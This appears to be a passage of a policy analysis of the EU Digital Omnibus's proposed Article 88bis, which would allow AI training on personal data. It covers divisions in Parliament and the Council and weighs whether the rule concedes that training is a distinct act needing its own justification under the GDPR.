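The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, describes a wide gap between the two members leading Parliament's work on it. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They had more than 1,500 amendments to consider before Parliament could settle its position.

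The Council was divided too. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify training on real personal data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. However, noyb names Germany among the position's supporters. Germany had pushed for looser data protection rules, and its reported complaints concerned cookies and trade secrets, so its vote against the position is poor evidence that it opposed the AI article.

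### What a special rule concedes

Supporters of Article 88bis want it because they think the law leaves the justification for training unsettled, even for data a company holds lawfully. If the right to store Maria's post already included a right to train on it, companies would not need a new article permitting it. In that sense, supporters concede that training is a distinct act that needs its own justification.

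The concession is limited, though. The article covers operating AI as well as developing it, so it doesn't single out training. The GDPR already has special provisions for employment, research and statistics, but hardly anyone concludes from this that compiling statistics harms the people counted. The recitals of the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (April 2026) also present the reforms as clarifications, and a legislature can clarify that an activity is lawful without deciding that it does anything new to people.

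Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a rule for AI would breach the GDPR's principle of technology neutrality, under which the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses. They could still regard training as a distinct act, because the ordinary test already requires a company to justify each new purpose. The forum's owner would therefore have to justify the training even if the GDPR never mentioned AI.

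The exception for sensitive data requires companies to keep such data out of a model's outputs when they can't delete it. For a trained model, that duty is useful only if the model may still reveal what it learned after the original record is gone.
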